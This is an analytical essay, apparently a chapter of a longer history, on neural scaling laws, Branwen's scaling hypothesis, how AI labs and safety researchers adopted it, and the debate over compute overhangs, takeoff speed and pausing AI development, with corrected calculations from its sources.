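Until then, the usual way to make a language model perform a task was to train it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often perform a task after being given only a few examples in its prompt. For instance, a user might type three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence. The model would translate the fourth without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot learning when the prompt contains an instruction but no examples.

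*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* reproduced a chart of average accuracy on 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size in every setting, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples, which meant that larger models were better at using those examples. GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on others, such as SuperGLUE, a demanding set of language-understanding tests.

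The formulas from January had not predicted this, and on some tasks, including arithmetic, the gains were also abrupt. This was arguably the more important result for safety researchers, because a developer could predict a model's loss without knowing what the model would be able to do.

### From the paper to the public

The evidence on how people received this work is patchy, but it suggests a quiet start, consistent with Branwen's doubt that organizations would change their plans. OpenAI began letting selected outside developers use GPT-3 in June 2020, and demonstrations then spread quickly. The AI Index wrongly dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July, two months after the paper, but that date probably reflects when most people noticed it.

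By February 2021 the idea had reached a wider group of researchers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report from that month, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. Several were optimistic that the trend would continue well beyond GPT-3. One compared building such models to building particle accelerators, which also requires large teams with many kinds of expertise.

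A few people concerned with AI risk had known about the results much earlier. Christiano and Cotra, named in the January paper's acknowledgments, had discussed the work or commented on drafts before publication.

### Why a power law at all

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its individual molecules. Physicists later derived that law from the motion of molecules, and the team hoped someone would do the same for neural networks. More than six years on, Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) still introduces scaling laws as an empirical finding, though several candidate explanations now exist.

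One of the simplest explanations starts from the long tail of patterns in language. Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT developed a version of it in 2023. Suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate patterns, from common grammar to the names of minor rivers, and that the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). Suppose too that a model with N parameters learns the most common patterns first and has room for a number proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from the patterns it has not learned, and adding up their contributions gives a total proportional to N^−α, which is a power law. An exponent of 0.076 would require frequencies that fall as k^−1.076, close to the 1/k rule that word frequencies in many languages roughly follow.

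On this account, models learn each pattern suddenly, and the curve is smooth only because there are so many patterns. Henighan and colleagues found some evidence against this. As models grew, the loss on individual images changed smoothly in essentially every case. But each image consisted of 3,072 tokens, so averaging over them could have hidden many small jumps.

The long-tail account also attributes the exponent to the data, whereas Liu and Gore's rival hypothesis, from 2026, attributes it to general features of the models. The 2020 experiments seem to favour the data explanation. The networks for mathematics, images and video were essentially identical apart from sequence length, yet their exponents for parameters ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. Baidu's earlier comparison across domains could not separate the two explanations as well, because it used a different design for each domain. Still,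 Liu and Gore's hypothesis is about current language models, and tiny images may not be a fair test of it.

### The loss curves of 2026

For several years after GPT-3, the leading companies published little about their models' losses. In November 2026, OpenAI released losses for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. According to Pachocki, as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Code is more predictable than web text, so these losses cannot be compared with GPT-3's 1.73.

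Progress between those points was very uneven. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Then the loss began to drop quickly. Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it.

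Under a standard scaling law, the reverse should happen. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a power law cuts the loss by a constant percentage, so the yearly drop in nats should slowly shrink. With the 2020 exponent for compute and no floor on the loss, a fall of 0.022 a year from a loss of about 0.9 requires compute to grow about 1.6-fold a year, while a fall of 0.156 a year from about 0.8 requires growth of about 77-fold. The exponent for code may well be different, so the exact figures are unreliable, but no plausible exponent would give similar compute growth for the two periods.

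Put this way, the slow years are as strange as the fast ones, since 1.6-fold is very modest growth for a company in OpenAI's position. To explain both, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. It seems a reasonable default, and it would mean that the steep line reflects a period of catching up and is a poor basis for extrapolation. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

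The published chart plots loss against date rather than resources, so it cannot show whether OpenAI improved its training recipe or just used more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help a great deal. Recent models on the same curve as the older ones would indicate more compute, while models well below it would indicate a better recipe.

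Recipes can improve by large amounts. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of public recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the better data was worth 12 times the compute and the better model designs 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times the compute. Because losses are hard to compare when the training data changes, they had to compare scores on fairly easy question sets. They also doubt that careful data selection helps very large models as much. But a 2020 forecaster who extended Kaplan and colleagues' line with compute alone would have missed these gains entirely.

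Capability can rise even when loss does not fall, which makes loss a weaker safety measure. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would cross each agreed limit on loss only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much such a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

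## The scaling hypothesis stated and adopted

The scaling curves of 2020 showed how fast a language model's loss would fall, but not whether a model with a lower loss would be able to reason. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in the months after GPT-3 came out, gave a reason to think it would. Branwen's "pretraining thesis" holds that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. The scaling hypothesis adds that large, simple networks will acquire this understanding in practice if developers give them enough data and compute.

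### From letters to reasoning

Branwen follows an imaginary model through training and gives its loss in bits per character. The numbers are illustrative and come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 |
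| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough grammar and meaning to write sensible sentences | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large because every character gives the model practice, but the skills learned later are rarely needed, so they reduce the average loss only slightly. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that has learned nothing about gender gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of loss. A model that has learned which pronoun fits avoids that loss, but the sentence has 73 characters, so the average falls by only 0.014 bits per character. Remembering that someone in the text died ten sentences ago lowers the average by less than 0.0001 bits per character.

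Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the hardest to gain and the most valuable. By then the model has learned grammar and common facts, and most of its remaining errors occur where a good guess depends on logic, cause and effect, or what the people in a story know about each other. Branwen compares this to human decisions, where almost everyone handles thousands of everyday actions equally well but one bad choice out of millions can put a person in jail.

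This argument seems sound for an ideal predictor, because perfectly predicting text in which people do sums requires the ability to do sums. A real network might not become that good at prediction.

### Why a network would stop memorizing

Branwen thinks of a large network as a collection of many smaller models whose predictions are averaged. The small models that memorize examples or use superficial cues learn fastest, so a network trained on little data relies on them. A table of a few thousand memorized sums may take less space than a general procedure for addition. But GPT-3's training text contained far more arithmetic than such a table could hold. As examples accumulate, the table has to grow while the procedure stays the same size. Eventually the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and training favours it, perhaps suddenly.

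Branwen explains few-shot learning in the same way. A model trained on thousands of slightly different tasks does better if it learns to pick up a task from context than if it learns each one separately, so nobody has to design this ability into the network.

The essay supports this with about 25 examples of what Branwen calls the blessings of scale. In one, agents that trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents that trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. The examples are suggestive, but Branwen chose them because they were successes, so they cannot show how often scale fails to help. The account of arithmetic was also a conjecture, not based on measurements of what happens inside GPT-3.

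### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing. Theorists already knew of algorithms that could solve any problem in principle, given a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been just as impractical. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists. Networks might have had to be impossibly large, or might have needed a different design to form abstractions. They might also have used all their capacity on facts and surface detail, which always lower the loss a little.

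Evidence changed Branwen's mind. In 2004 the idea had seemed close to numerology. Even in early 2020, Branwen thought results from other large models showed the curves starting to bend, which would have made it hard to justify building models with many more than 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its curve had not bent.

### A loss that did not halve

According to the essay, GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This comparison mistakenly mixes units. The first number is in bits, since it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. The second comes from OpenAI's formula for the GPT-3 models, which gives nats.

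| Unit | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for GPT-2, nats for GPT-3 (the essay) | 3.32 | 1.73 | 48% |
| Nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |

Even the 25 percent is approximate, because the two losses come from different collections of text. But it is close to the scaling law's prediction. OpenAI's formula has an exponent of 0.048, so using about 250 times the compute of a standard run for a model the size of GPT-2 should reduce the loss by 23 percent.

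The mistake does little harm to Branwen's argument, and correcting it strengthens part of it. If few-shot learning came with a fall in loss of only a quarter, then a small reduction in loss can bring a large gain in ability, as Branwen was trying to show. The essay also projects that a successor with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24. GPT-3's loss and the projected loss are both in nats, so the projected fall of 28 percent is calculated correctly. The next fall would therefore be slightly larger than the last one, although the essay makes it look much smaller. However, the projection assumes that the curve continues well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

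The correction does not help anyone predict which abilities a lower loss would bring. Branwen admitted not knowing, and knew of nobody who did.

### Human-level prediction

The essay's benchmark for human performance is a bigger problem. Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model truly understood everything if it could predict text as well as a person, at about 0.7 bits per character. In a footnote, Branwen guesses that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's. On that assumption, Branwen calculates that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of around $10 trillion in 2020.

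Branwen also mixes units by taking the factor of two from comparisons of perplexity and applying it to the loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss to about 1.04 nats, which by the same formula takes only about 40,000 times the compute.

GPT-3 may already have passed the benchmark, though few people who used it in 2020 would have said that it understood everything. Its loss was 2.50 bits per token, or roughly 0.6 bits per character, assuming about 1.4 tokens per word and about six characters per word including the space.

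In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text and collected 18,530 guesses. The people were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice did not help much, as seven people who spent roughly five hours guessing scored about the same as everyone else.

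In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the team used their answers to estimate human perplexity. People again did worse than small versions of GPT-2. This result is less certain because the method penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage. Unfamiliar tokens may also have hurt the players in the first experiment, since the gap shrank considerably when the team counted only whole-word tokens.

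GPT-2 could therefore predict text better than people even though it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, which broad knowledge helps it do. This partly supports Branwen's worry about surface detail. Ideal prediction would still require reasoning, but a model can match human loss without reasoning as well as a human, so human loss cannot serve as the threshold for human-level reasoning.

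### The strong and weak forms

The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that scales well, such as the transformer, they can produce more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

In its weak form, the hypothesis holds that scale matters a great deal but researchers must still invent the right algorithms. They would reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain one module at a time, and each module would improve with size. After that, getting from an artificial rat to an artificial human would mostly require making it bigger.

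The two forms imply very different timetables. If the strong form is true, the main obstacle is unwillingness to pay for computation, and Branwen thought much of the necessary hardware already existed (an overhang). If the weak form is true, a decade or two of research may remain.

Branwen attributed the strong form to OpenAI, especially Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and the weak form to DeepMind. Google Brain seemed to Branwen too practical and too focused on the short term to care about either. Branwen, an outsider, inferred these positions from the laboratories' publications and researchers' posts on Twitter.

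### OpenAI's position

Other accounts of OpenAI mostly agree. A few months before GPT-3, Karen Hao's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020) described a spectrum of opinion about general AI. People at one end thought that the necessary techniques already existed and that researchers only had to scale and assemble them. Hao wrote that OpenAI had consistently been almost exclusively at that end. MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, recalling a "religious" level of belief that the gains from scale would not stop. In February 2026, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held the view he had set out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". This view was not specifically about language models, and he considered it basically the same as Sutton's bitter lesson.

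Recollections from people whose bet succeeded deserve some caution. The earlier statements are also a little weaker than the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that scale is sufficient. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had long asserted that immense computing power, together with reinforcement learning, was a necessary step toward its goal. That allows for other necessary steps, and the word "assemble" in Hao's account also implies that researchers would still have work to do. OpenAI clearly bet more on scale than its rivals did, but the evidence that it thought scale was sufficient is weaker.

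### DeepMind and Google Brain

Branwen's account of the other laboratories fits 2020 fairly well. Branwen predicted in the essay that competitors would lack the courage to follow OpenAI until it was too late. In late October, five months after GPT-3, Branwen knew of no new dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) larger than Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter Microsoft model that predated GPT-3.

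That prediction failed within two years. By May 2022, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described both DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritizing scale. Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Training such a large model does not prove that a laboratory believed the strong form of the hypothesis, since a company may build one simply because its rival has.

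The evidence for DeepMind is more direct. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They hypothesized that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters" while steadily broadening the range of training tasks. This is close to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, although Branwen had attributed the weak form to DeepMind.

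Gato's results gave the hypothesis only modest support. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, and of three model sizes, the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. But Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating specialist agents that had learned them one by one. Reed and colleagues also ran a more demanding test of whether broad training helped with new tasks. They withheld four tasks, trained a 364-million-parameter version on the rest, and then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each withheld task. Training on all the other data gave the best results on two of the tasks. On a third, it was no better than training on similar tasks alone. On the fourth, an Atari boxing game, a network with no previous training seemed to do best, perhaps because the game looked so different from the other data.

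Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, wrote on Twitter on 14 May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The full thread, reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, is more qualified. De Freitas said models had to become safer, more efficient and faster as well as bigger, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He thought solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver general intelligence, and added that Sutskever was right. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of this approach, acknowledged that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough.

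The thread shows that the line between the two forms had blurred. A new kind of memory requires inventing an algorithm, which sounds like the weak form, but de Freitas counted it as part of scaling. The remaining disagreement was largely about how fundamental the missing inventions were. One researcher's tweets and one team's paper do not establish what DeepMind as a whole believed.

### How safety researchers took it up

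In 2021, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, summarized Branwen's essay in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah called the scaling hypothesis "easily the most important hypothesis relevant to AI forecasting" and to models of how AI would develop, considered the essay the best public account of it, and found it "a bit shocking" how few people took the hypothesis seriously.

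Shah's summary was somewhat more optimistic about costs than Branwen's essay. Shah wrote that the scaling laws showed models reaching an interesting level of loss with resources that seemed feasible in the near future. Branwen estimated that matching human prediction would cost $10 trillion, though useful abilities might appear much earlier.

As far as Shah could tell, the scaling hypothesis's main effect on the safety community was to make it more fashionable to expect advanced AI soon. It had not changed safety research much, although Shah knew of three or four researchers who had switched topics because of it.

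Shah argued in the comments that if developers can get strong abilities from huge amounts of nearly free data, as the hypothesis implies, an alignment method that doesn't use such data will produce weaker systems, and competitors will ignore it. Any practical method would therefore have to use pretraining, either in the model that acts or in the reward model that scores its actions.

Shah also argued that the training data matters much more than the training objective. Choosing an objective such as "predict the next word" takes perhaps tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions. Researchers should therefore not assume that a language model is "trying" to predict the next word in every situation. Shah thought it was probably wrong to expect a model to deliberately make people more predictable so that its later guesses would be easier, as it might if that were its goal.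 Another commenter replied that some objectives might still make a safe result far more likely, and Shah agreed that the argument did not rule this out.

A member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group building an open model similar to GPT-3, drew a more alarming conclusion from the order in which models learn, but stressed that this was a personal intuition and not the group's view. Getting the grammar right reduces the loss much more than getting the logic right. A model might therefore memorize obscure facts over many orders of magnitude of compute, seem poor at reasoning throughout, and then improve quickly once it had little else to learn, with almost no warning from the loss curve. On this view, if scale turned out to be nearly sufficient, alignment researchers needed a plan for language models well before those models looked dangerous.

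The OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic took a more cautious public position than the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues described a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. This description leaves open whether scale is sufficient for general intelligence.

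### Branwen's predictions for 2023 and 2024

In the 2022 review, Branwen wrote that the curves still had not bent and made predictions for the next two years. Branwen later added notes assessing many of these predictions.

| Prediction in May 2022 | Later verdict |
|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity will keep large companies from giving the public direct access to powerful models | Wrong, and the most important miss: ChatGPT's success pushed them into it |
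| Somebody will get around to generating music | Right |
| Deep learning will overtake older methods on data in tables | Largely right, though specialists dispute it |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Not yet proven; researchers moved on |
| Models will learn continually if training never stops | Supported by research but not used in practice |
| A larger Gato may or may not generalize remarkably well | Unknown: Google redirected DeepMind to building Gemini |
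| At least one development will surprise everyone | Right: ChatGPT |

The record is mixed, and Branwen both made and graded the predictions. Two of them could hardly have failed: that Gato's successor "may or may not" generalize, and that something surprising would happen. The two most specific claims about problems scale would solve, which concern fooled vision models and continual learning, remain unconfirmed. Very few of the predictions include a number, and none in the table has a probability, although Branwen mocked experts in a 2020 essay for refusing to make numerical predictions.

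In one of the more tentative guesses, Branwen suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, because language models were getting good at code and could be combined with search. That guess looks better from late 2026, now that OpenAI's models have begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, though this came later than the two years under review. Branwen also asked in the 2020 essay whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race toward models 100 times larger that handled text, images and video and could plan and act. In October 2025 Branwen added the answer "Roughly, yes" to the essay.

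## The overhang argument after GPT-3

Branwen thought the main obstacle to much stronger AI was unwillingness to pay for computation. If so, a few executives could remove it by deciding to spend more. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, quantified this possibility in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 27 July 2020, two months after GPT-3. Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people could have built transformative AI but had not, because nobody had realized it was possible. Once somebody realized it, the resulting system would be far more capable than anyone expected.

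Jones feared that the world was already in an overhang and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

### The price of a run 100 times larger

Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. The computing estimate assumed data-centre chips that cost $10,000 each, perform 30 trillion operations a second and pay for themselves over a year, which comes to roughly $1,000 per petaflop-day. Jones also calculated a floor of $25 per petaflop-day, based on a $1,000 gaming card running at its full rated speed, but strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it. At these two prices, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days would cost between about $91,000 and $3.6 million.

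| Price per petaflop-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones thought it entirely plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a hundredfold increase. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

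The post also put the cost of a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 at $1 billion, apparently by taking GPT-3's training compute to be about 1,000 petaflop-days. At $1,000 per petaflop-day, $1 billion buys only about 275 times GPT-3's compute. This error does not affect the estimate for a run 100 times larger.

Chip supply, networking and data were also possible limits. GPT-3's chips were worth about 1 percent of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so one run 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500. Jones thought engineers could design around this problem, but might not be able to test their designs within months. Jones was less worried about data. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute might need 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books contain more words than that.

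The technology site Slashdot carried the post's opening the next day, in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), and many of its readers were unimpressed. One called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct. On LessWrong, one reader worried that the post would persuade other companies to compete with OpenAI. A moderator promoted it anyway, reasoning that the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers and that open discussion would help people coordinate.

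### Three meanings of overhang

The word soon caused confusion. Stein-Perlman asked some friends what it meant, got different answers, and advised people to define the term or avoid it (*Taboo “compute overhang”*, 2023). Three meanings matter most for strategy because each supports a different conclusion.

| What is in surplus | What would release it | Conclusion people draw |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, because software has lagged behind | A new program | The first advanced AI could at once run fast or in many copies, so safety work must come first |
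| Money and chips that nobody has spent on a single run | A decision to spend | Much stronger systems may be close, so researchers should prepare for current designs |
| Chips and better methods that pile up during a pause | The end of the pause | Progress may jump when the pause ends, so steady progress may be safer |

The oldest version of the overhang argument is that hardware could advance faster than software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* when discussing how suddenly AI might surpass people. GPT-3 illustrates why many copies of a model could plausibly run at once. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the compute that trained GPT-3 could generate about 900 billion tokens, three times as many as the model trained on. A company that had just trained an artificial worker would already have the chips to run many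 copies of it.

Jones was mainly concerned with unused money and chips. This surplus is a reason for urgency, but it does not show whether slowing down would help. In the comments, Jones complained that much AI safety work seemed designed for hypothetical AI and would do little for the systems companies were building.

### The forecast against the record

The compute figures for Gopher and PaLM below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) lists the training data for a 530-billion-parameter model built by Microsoft and Nvidia. Allowing for the number of passes through each dataset, the model trained on about 270 billion tokens, which gives its compute by the usual formula. The last three figures are estimates from *Models over 1e25 FLOP* by Epoch AI, a research group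 that tracks the growth of AI.

| Model | Developer | Published | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | January 2022 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
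| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |

Jones later gave 18 months as the longest reasonable reading of "months". By January 2022, 18 months after the post, the largest run in the table had used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. The hundredfold increase arrived with Gemini in December 2023, 41 months after the post. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini are low-precision estimates, so GPT-4 might have reached that level nine months earlier, which would still have been far too late for the forecast.

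Publication dates can make a fast response look slow. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, months after Jones's post, and announced it a year later. Gopher was still less than twice the size of GPT-3.

Training compute grew steadily instead of jumping. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. At fourfold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, which is close to how long it took. Jones's forecast required growth of about 22-fold a year.

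Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and admitted that reality had fallen well short of the fears Jones had expressed in it. Jones had reacted to GPT-3 by dropping everything to work on AI safety, and had treated this extreme reaction as typical, but knew of nobody else who had done the same. Persuading people with large budgets was also much harder than Jones had thought. One commenter compared AI companies to established carmakers, which took years to switch to electric cars even though they could easily see that those were the future. Jones added, "I am not unhappy about this."

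Jones now saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase over GPT-3's compute within 18 months, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely. A year later, PaLM came close to the tenfold increase, using 8 times GPT-3's compute.

Limited hardware was probably part of the explanation, along with reluctance. Smith and colleagues trained their model on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, which had 4,480 chips. When they ran 3,360 of the chips together, each performed about 113 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the whole machine would have needed about two years for a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's. A single copy of their model took up 280 chips, and they had to combine three ways of dividing the work to train it efficiently. A company with $1 billion to spend would first have had to build a much larger machine.

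The final training run for GPT-4 cost roughly $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, far less than Jones had thought a run of that size might cost. Jones was therefore right that companies could afford much larger runs, but wrong about how quickly they would carry them out. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that an earlier compute overhang existed between about 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small compared with the hardware available. Growth then slowed once runs exceeded about 10²² operations and required dedicated clusters, a point GPT-3 had already passed by a factor of 30.

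### Training and thinking time in Hex

Jones's next project tested whether small experiments could predict the results of expensive ones. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

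Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning from self-play. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the improved play. The networks ranged from one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and training them all took about 500 hours of chip time. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play 1,024 matches against each rival on the same board size. Jones used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the scale.

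Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Since a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, the odds of winning grow as

odds ∝ C^(500/400) = C^1.25

Doubling the compute therefore gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, or a 70 percent chance of winning. Jones rounded this to two thirds and noticed that a much simpler contest gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time.

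Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and performance improved smoothly. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

At Jared Kaplan's suggestion, Jones also varied how much the agents searched during play. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute at play time, with no loss of strength. For a fixed Elo rating, this means

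play compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

An agent that needed to examine 450 positions per move could, with ten times the training, play as well by examining 30. This trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at play time than in training. Jones reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

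This complicates the idea of an overhang, because a company with spare chips can also use them to improve a model it has already trained, and a cap on training runs would not prevent that. Trading training compute for search has limits, since each agent's strength levelled off as its search grew, and Hex has simple rules and a clear winner. But later language models also used large amounts of compute after training. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because those models use extra compute when answering.

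### Faster progress now to avoid a jump later

By 2023 people were using the overhang argument to justify building artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly. Hardware improves every year, so the later someone builds AGI, the more powerful the hardware it will run on. Building AGI sooner, while compute is still scarce, might force it to improve gradually and give people time to adapt.

OpenAI adopted this reasoning in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. Shorter timelines would probably make coordination easier and lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

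A LessWrong commenter found this puzzling because companies still had plenty of room to increase compute. Another replied that Altman probably meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The two commenters were using "overhang" in different senses. Waiting could let hardware get further ahead of software, as the second commenter said, but building AGI sooner would not remove the unspent money and chips that Jones had described. That surplus was still large when Altman wrote, since the largest run in the table used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4.

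OpenAI's conduct also drew criticism from the blogger Scott Alexander. In a passage quoted in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023), he argued that a company that wanted gradual adaptation would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

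### Would a pause end in a jump?

Opponents of a pause in AI development used a related argument. According to *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3. If safety research requires access to strong models, its progress depends on how long researchers can work with such models before they become dangerous.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) illustrates this with an example. Suppose AI gains one point of capability a year and becomes dangerous at ten points. If development pauses for nine years and then catches up completely during the tenth, AI becomes dangerous on the original date, but researchers get only months with advanced models. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, the danger arrives nine years later and researchers get as much time with advanced models as they would have had without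 the pause. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) places the likely outcome somewhere between the two, without specifying where.

There is little historical evidence that technological progress fully catches up after a pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event paused progress and faster growth followed. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the land speed record while aircraft engines kept improving. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

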